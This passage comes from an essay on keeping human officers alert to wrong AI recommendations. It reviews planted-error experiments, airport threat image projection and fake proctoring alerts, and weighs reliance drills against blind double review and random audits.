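The lack of feedback may explain why this result differs from Berlin's. Participants apparently got no sign that the first three suggestions had been wrong, so anyone who accepted them had no reason to become more careful. But the experiments also differ in how accurate the later suggestions were. Here, four of the next seven were wrong, so people who had started with three correct ones soon had plenty of errors to notice. In Berlin, a long run of correct diagnoses followed the early failure, which is much more like an office whose system is right 95 percent of the time.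 Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already hold firm beliefs about AI, or may judge each suggestion afresh.

The results give some support to the idea that people's beliefs about AI are firm. Among participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with a poor opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Opinion of AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that three wrong suggestions are not enough to make a trusting person sceptical.

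Participants caught 82 percent of simple mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Someone who does not know a rule cannot see that a recommendation breaks it, however alert she is. If an office planted only obvious errors, such as a claimant's age that contradicts her date of birth, its officers could score well and still accept recommendations that misapply the law.

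Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They corrected fewer suggestions than the other participants did, both wrong ones and right ones. This is evidence that extra work makes people more reluctant to override, an effect the previous section could illustrate only with invented numbers. An office that plants errors to encourage overrides could therefore cancel the benefit by requiring a long form for each override.

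Beck and colleagues themselves suggest a follow-up experiment with deliberately manipulated cases placed throughout the task instead of only at the start.

### Recruiters with a weaker AI

In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from an AI. Those who had a weaker AI did better than those who had a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that people with a very good AI put in less effort and leave the decision to it. The experiment is sometimes cited as proof that errors keep people attentive.

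This experiment varied the quality of the whole system rather than planting individual errors among otherwise good advice, and the recruiters knew how good their system was. They may have worked harder because of what they had read about the AI rather than because of any mistake they came across. If so, the experiment supports the idea that expecting errors makes people check, but provides no evidence about feedback.

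The more serious objection is that the stronger AI alone may have been more accurate than both groups of recruiters. In an invented example, the stronger AI judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly, recruiters using it judge 84 correctly, and recruiters using a weaker AI judge 86 correctly. Recruiters do better with the weaker AI, but the employer would get the best decisions by following the stronger AI without them. The result would favour a weaker system only if recruiters using it beat the stronger AI working alone, or if there were another reason to have a person decide.

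Planting errors avoids part of this problem because the genuine advice stays as good as it was. An officer who used the stronger AI but became as alert as the recruiters with the weaker one might do better than either group. The experiment did not test this combination.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has the longest-running live practice of this kind. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, or displays a complete image of a bag that does not exist. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. She then gets a message that the threat was artificial or, if she didn't press the button, that she missed it. The system records each screener's results, which airports can use for training and assessment.

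The practice addresses a well-established weakness in visual search, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported an experiment in which volunteers searched artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that this happens mainly because people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

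In the same experiments, short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets during longer periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This is some of the best evidence that known cases can improve performance on unknown ones. But greater willingness to report also produces more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport usually means that someone searches a bag for a few minutes, while in a welfare office it means that an officer rejects a correct recommendation.

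It is much harder to tell whether projection improves detection at real checkpoints. An airport that uses it on every lane has no comparison group, and real bombs are so rare that nobody can calculate what share screeners miss. A rising score on projected images may mean that screeners have become better at finding threats, or that they now recognise the images in the library.

Even a proven benefit for airport screeners might not carry over to officers who receive wrong advice. In the basic form of the practice, nobody tells the screener that a bag is safe, and she fails by missing a threat. An officer with a wrong recommendation fails by following it. The Berlin students became better at noticing unreported faults but not at resisting a wrong diagnosis, which suggests that the two abilities are fairly separate. A bomb is also visible in the image if the screener looks in the right place,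 whereas an officer may have to telephone an employer to discover that a recommendation is wrong. A closer comparison would be a scanner that marks some bags as safe, with a threat projected into one of those bags.

### Fake alerts for exam proctors

The experiment closest to a decision about someone's rights comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results inform university admissions and visa decisions. An AI model checks each test taker's typing rhythm for signs that they are copying text instead of composing it. If it raises an alert, a human proctor watches the recording and decides whether the person broke the rules.

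For *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake alerts to recordings of test takers who had already passed the normal security review. They put these recordings into the ordinary review queue without telling the proctors. The test takers' results were not at risk because their scores were already certified. The researchers used 170 recordings in early 2025 and another 170 that July, after changing the proctors' instructions.

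Proctors rejected 50 percent of the fake alerts in the first round. Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, adds that they regularly scored above 90 percent on the company's accuracy checks. Those checks had evidently not shown how often proctors would accept a false alert, which is a strong argument for measuring this rate directly.

Under the revised instructions, proctors could uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Irregular typing was no longer on the list of things to look for, presumably because it only repeated the AI's reason for the alert. In the second round, proctors rejected 71 percent of the fake alerts.

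| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, original instructions | Fake alerts rejected, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| All | 50% | 71% |

The figures by nationality are rough because each group had between 15 and 30 people per round, but the gap between Chinese and Western test takers in the first round is too large to be explained by chance. Planted errors help find such gaps because the researchers know that every one of these alerts was false. With ordinary overrides, an office first has to find out which ones were right. The method would be stronger if the recordings differed only in the person's apparent nationality, which is impossible with video of real people but easy with a written benefit claim.

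Belzak and colleagues credit the new instructions for the improvement between the rounds, but the rounds took place months apart with different recordings, and something else may have changed in between. The improvement does not show whether planting fake alerts works as a remedy, because proctors did not know they had seen any and so could not have learned from them.

Rejections of genuine alerts also rose, from 9 to 13 percent. Nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct. If all of them were correct, the same change in the running caseload would mean catching about 10 more of the 50 wrong recommendations and rejecting 38 more of the 950 right ones. An office that looked only at its planted errors would see the improvement but not the extra rejections.

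### How strong the evidence is

No published trial appears to have tested planted errors as a remedy in asylum, welfare, policing or court decisions. One may exist under another name, and agencies that run such tests internally have little reason to publish them. The grades below therefore rest on studies of students, online volunteers, recruiters, exam proctors and baggage screening. Each grade is about whether a practice would make officers accept fewer of a system's own wrong recommendations.

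| Practice | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | Low to moderate | People check more, but mainly for the kind of failure they met |
| Planted errors in live work | Low | A small experiment with feedback found a benefit, and a large one apparently without it found none |
| A worse system | Very low | The stronger AI alone may do better than people with either system |
| Errors used to measure | None as a remedy, good as a measure | Proctors in a real queue accepted half of the fake alerts |

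Planting errors in live work gets a lower grade than training because hardly anyone has tested it the way its supporters intend, with errors spread through months of work and feedback after each one. This lack of testing leaves its effectiveness uncertain but doesn't show that it fails.

A direct test would plant and reveal errors for a randomly chosen half of an office's officers, then compare how often each half catches the system's own, genuine errors. Suppose officers normally catch 40 percent of genuine errors and planting raises the share to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the office would need about 97 genuine errors in each half. At 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations, this means nearly 2,000 recommendations in each half, and more if some officers are much better than others. Someone would also have to re-examine all these files to find the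 genuine errors.

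## Planting errors in real casework

An office could run that trial itself, but it would first need a safe way to show an officer a wrong recommendation. Hunter and colleagues have the most detailed plan, a "reliance drill" with five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, look for any harm it caused, and correct the over-reliance it revealed. In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but medically important mistake. The email system can block sending during the drill, and a doctor who misses the mistake is told immediately.

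Regulators have suggested similar tests in much less detail. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" (in retail, sending pretend customers to test staff) as an option to consider, not as something it expects. Its wording is odd, because it has officers receive misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this would test whether someone can talk an officer out of a correct override. The Dutch consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes the more obvious version, in which the organisation occasionally introduces misleading data or outputs and checks that officers notice. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the responses, adds suggestions for mixed results and control questions to keep the work from becoming routine.

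### Choosing the errors

An officer should be able to catch a planted error without the AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, so accepting a wrong recommendation does not always count. To check the planted errors, an office can first give the invented files, without recommendations, to officers who will not take part in the drill, then drop any file that most of them get wrong.

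The measured catch rate depends heavily on how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors overall, 29 percent of those that were two points off, and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

The office should also count a planted error as caught only when the officer's decision corrects it, not when the officer merely expresses doubt. The experts often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, and 17 percent where it was correct. An officer who notes that something looks odd and then stops the benefit anyway has not helped the claimant.

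Errors found in appeals and audits are the best models for planted errors, because invented ones can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers, not people, with 100 errors inserted into research papers. The models found the first set so easily that it was useless as a test. Writing harder errors often meant deleting a sentence instead of adding a false one. The equivalent in a welfare office is a case summary that leaves out the date a job ended.

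An office can use a language model to write the wrong recommendations it plants. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, and it generated arguments for the wrong heart condition. But they also instructed it to be as convincing as possible, and an office that did the same might plant errors more persuasive than those its system actually makes. Writing the recommendations in advance is also safer than putting an instruction to mislead into a live system.

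### Invented people and blocked results

The claimants should be invented too. Suppose 50 officers each receive 20 wrong recommendations about real people and accept 12 of them, leaving the office with 600 wrong decisions to stop. If its safeguard fails once in 100 times, six people lose money because of errors the state planted. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends injecting anomalies regularly, but only where this affects no individuals and does not impair the officers' performance. A closed case with the names removed is a possible compromise, as long as the drill cannot reopen the decision.

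Invented cases can pass for real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, creates samples for which it knows the right answer and sends them through its normal workflow. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory submitted 973 such samples from 2015 to 2018 and completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

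A benefit claim is harder to fake than a laboratory sample, because a careful officer may telephone the claimant or the employer. If nobody answers, the drill puts officers at a disadvantage for making the inquiries that a good decision needs. Someone therefore has to answer the telephone as the invented employer and reply to letters.

A hidden marker in the file can stop the payment system from acting on the result and stop the letter from going out. It should also keep the case out of fraud registers, performance statistics and the data for retraining the model. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly time drills to avoid emergencies, or that staff could suspend the drills. Where the risk is always too high, as in nuclear command, they would run drills only in a training environment. That may also be the right place to test custody officers, because an officer who spends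 20 minutes on an invented suspect at night may keep a real one in a cell for longer.

Once the officer has decided, the office tells her that the case was a test and shows her the document that settles it. Hunter and colleagues add a debriefing, which should explain that the AI also notices things people miss, so that she does not start to distrust everything. They would first warn an officer who keeps failing, and later send her on a course. If many officers fail, they would consider changing the process or, as a last resort, removing the AI. Officers will talk about the tests, so the office needs several versions of each case.

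### What 20 invented cases can measure

Suppose the office adds 20 invented cases, all with wrong recommendations, to an officer's 1,000 genuine ones. At 20 minutes per file, they take her less than seven hours. She catches 8 of the 20, or 40 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20) = 0.21

The office therefore knows her true catch rate only to within about 21 percentage points either way. If 50 officers do the same, the office has 1,000 results, and the margin for their average shrinks to about 3 points. This works only if the cases vary, because if all 50 officers receive the same 20 files, the office learns precisely how they handle those files but much less about how they would handle others.

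Hunter and colleagues' rate of one planted error per thousand files is too low to measure how well an individual officer catches errors. An officer who needs nine weeks to read 1,000 files would take nearly three and a half years to encounter 20 planted errors. An office with 50 such officers would have 50 results after nine weeks, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The office should also add some invented cases with correct recommendations, to measure how often officers reject those. In the experiment with teaching videos, experts disagreed with 10 percent of the AI's correct outputs. At the same rate, officers would reject 95 correct recommendations in the caseload. If every invented case had a wrong recommendation, an officer who recognised one would also know to reject its recommendation.

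### When planting improves decisions

If planting errors raises the officer's catch rate for genuine errors from 40 to 50 percent, she corrects 25 of the 50 instead of 20. Rejecting 5 more of the 950 correct recommendations would cancel that gain. This would happen if the share of correct recommendations she rejects rose from 4 percent to just about 4.5 percent.

A larger rise is likely if drills only make her more suspicious. If her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stays the same (a d-prime of 1.5), she would have to reject about 64 right recommendations to catch half of the errors. To catch half while still rejecting only 38, she would need a d-prime of about 1.75. The last column of the table shows the harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

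| Officer | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Total errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without drills | 20 | 38 | 68 | 188 |
| More discerning after drills | 25 | 38 | 63 | 163 |
| Only more suspicious after drills | 25 | 64 | 89 | 189 |

Even the more discerning officer makes more errors than the 50 the AI would make alone, so a better catch rate is not enough to meet the override condition. Drills that only make officers suspicious are worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

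To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of half a point, an office would need about 23,000 correct recommendations in each half of a trial. Fifty officers, half of them with drills, would supply just enough if they were similar and each handled 1,000 recommendations. Someone would then have to re-examine all of their overrides, roughly 2,900 files.

Hunter and colleagues propose a smaller experiment in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have AI advice with one or two planted errors and get immediate feedback. The researchers would compare overall scores as well as over-reliance to see whether the drills made people too sceptical. An optional fourth group would see the same errors without feedback. This group seems essential, because without it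 the researchers couldn't tell whether the feedback mattered.

### Objections

Even an otherwise harmless drill delays decisions for real people. If fifty officers each spend 20 minutes on each of 20 invented cases, they use 333 hours, enough to read 1,000 genuine files. If drills raised the catch rate by 10 points without increasing wrongful rejections, each extra correction would take about 80 minutes of an officer's time. Most claimants would probably accept that delay, but without the improvement they would wait longer with no benefit.

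Officers may resent an employer that lies to them. Houston's laboratory publicly announces its tests but hides which cases they are. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) notes that analysts elsewhere always know when they are taking a proficiency test, whereas its own analysts in five sections do not. An office can likewise explain the programme to officers and their unions before it starts, so that officers know they will face tests, much as employees know that their company sends fake scam emails. This answers the complaint about lying fairly well, but it does not address the stress of being tested. In an earlier version of their proposal, Hunter and colleagues warned that constant testing could make staff anxious. They also worry that people might switch to unmonitored AI tools from the internet, which in a welfare office could expose claimants' personal data.

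Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which is a serious obstacle to planting errors about real people. Invented claimants avoid this problem because they have no personal data. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that a prediction is not inaccurate if the organisation intends it as a score and not as a statement of fact. This would be a poor defence for an office that planted a false fraud score of 0.9 for a real claimant, because entering a number it knows to be false is not predicting. The officer's test result is also personal data. Recording that she failed is inaccurate if a reasonable colleague would have accepted the planted recommendation, so at least two people should agree on the right answer before the office uses a case.

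The planted errors may not resemble the errors the system actually makes. Suppose officers catch 70 percent of planted errors that rely on outdated data and 10 percent of those that misapply a rule. If the office plants equal numbers of each, it measures a catch rate of 40 percent. If four-fifths of the genuine errors misapply a rule and the others rely on outdated data, the true rate is 22 percent. The office can correct for this by weighting each kind of error by how common it is, but it can't do that for errors nobody has discovered yet.

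Managers may use the results to punish individuals. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned against shifting responsibility to officers for mistakes that often result from wider choices. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautions that monitoring can make officers less willing to challenge an algorithm. Individual scores are also a weak basis for punishment. If all 50 officers had the same true catch rate of 40 percent, two or three of them would catch 4 or fewer of their 20 planted errors by chance, and about three would catch 12 or more.

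Managers should therefore see only the pooled results, except when an officer misses all 20 planted errors. An officer whose true catch rate was 40 percent would do that only about once in 27,000 times, so managers should look for an explanation, starting with her workload.

An office may also dislike its pooled result. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* welcomes Houston's programme as a source of the statistical data that forensic science lacks. A claimant's lawyer could use similar data from a welfare office. If officers caught only 5 percent of planted errors, that would be good evidence that their involvement is not meaningful. The office therefore has a reason to avoid tests that the public has a reason to want, so a regulator may have to require them.

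### Blind double review and random audit

Two other checks need no deception. In a blind double review, two officers decide the same case without knowing each other's decision. The Houston laboratory introduced this for firearms evidence, according to Houston Forensic Science Center (2015). The EDPS contrasts it with sequential review, in which a second person confirms or challenges a visible decision.

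Suppose both officers have the same rates as the officer in the caseload and their mistakes are unrelated. They would then disagree in about 97 of the 1,000 cases, and the result depends on who settles those cases. The table gives averages.

| Who decides | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Two officers, then a third like them | 17.6 | 4.4 | 36.8 |
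| Two officers, then a third who is always right | 32 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

With an ordinary third officer, the total falls by nearly half, but the three officers together catch slightly fewer wrong recommendations than one officer alone, because each accepts most wrong recommendations and the majority decides. An office that wants to prevent wrongful refusals should therefore send disagreements to someone with the time and information to investigate them fully.

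The two officers will probably make related mistakes, because both have seen the same wrong recommendation. Hiding the recommendation from the second officer would help. Double review adds about 365 hours of reading per 1,000 cases, compared with less than seven for a drill, so most offices would have time for it only in their most harmful decisions, such as detention or stopping a family's main income.

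In a random audit, reviewers re-examine a sample of cases after officers have decided them. The EDPS's checklist gives 10 percent as an example. For one officer, that sample is 100 files, about 5 of them with genuine wrong recommendations, which is far too few to measure her catch rate. For 50 officers, the sample contains about 250 wrong recommendations, which narrows the margin of error to about 6 percentage points. The audit takes five times as many hours as using 20 invented cases per officer and measures the catch rate less precisely.

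Nevertheless, an audit has two large advantages. It measures how officers handle the errors the system really makes, including any kinds nobody thought to plant. It also finds people the office can help. The sample would contain about 150 wrong recommendations officers accepted and 190 right ones they rejected, and the office could correct many of those decisions.

However, audits usually come too late to prevent harm, and the EDPS points out that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Auditors also make mistakes, whereas the office knows the right answer to a well-prepared invented case. An office that has tried neither audits nor drills should probably start with an audit. It can then model its planted errors on those the audit finds, and use later audits to check whether officers who have had drills catch more of the system's own errors.
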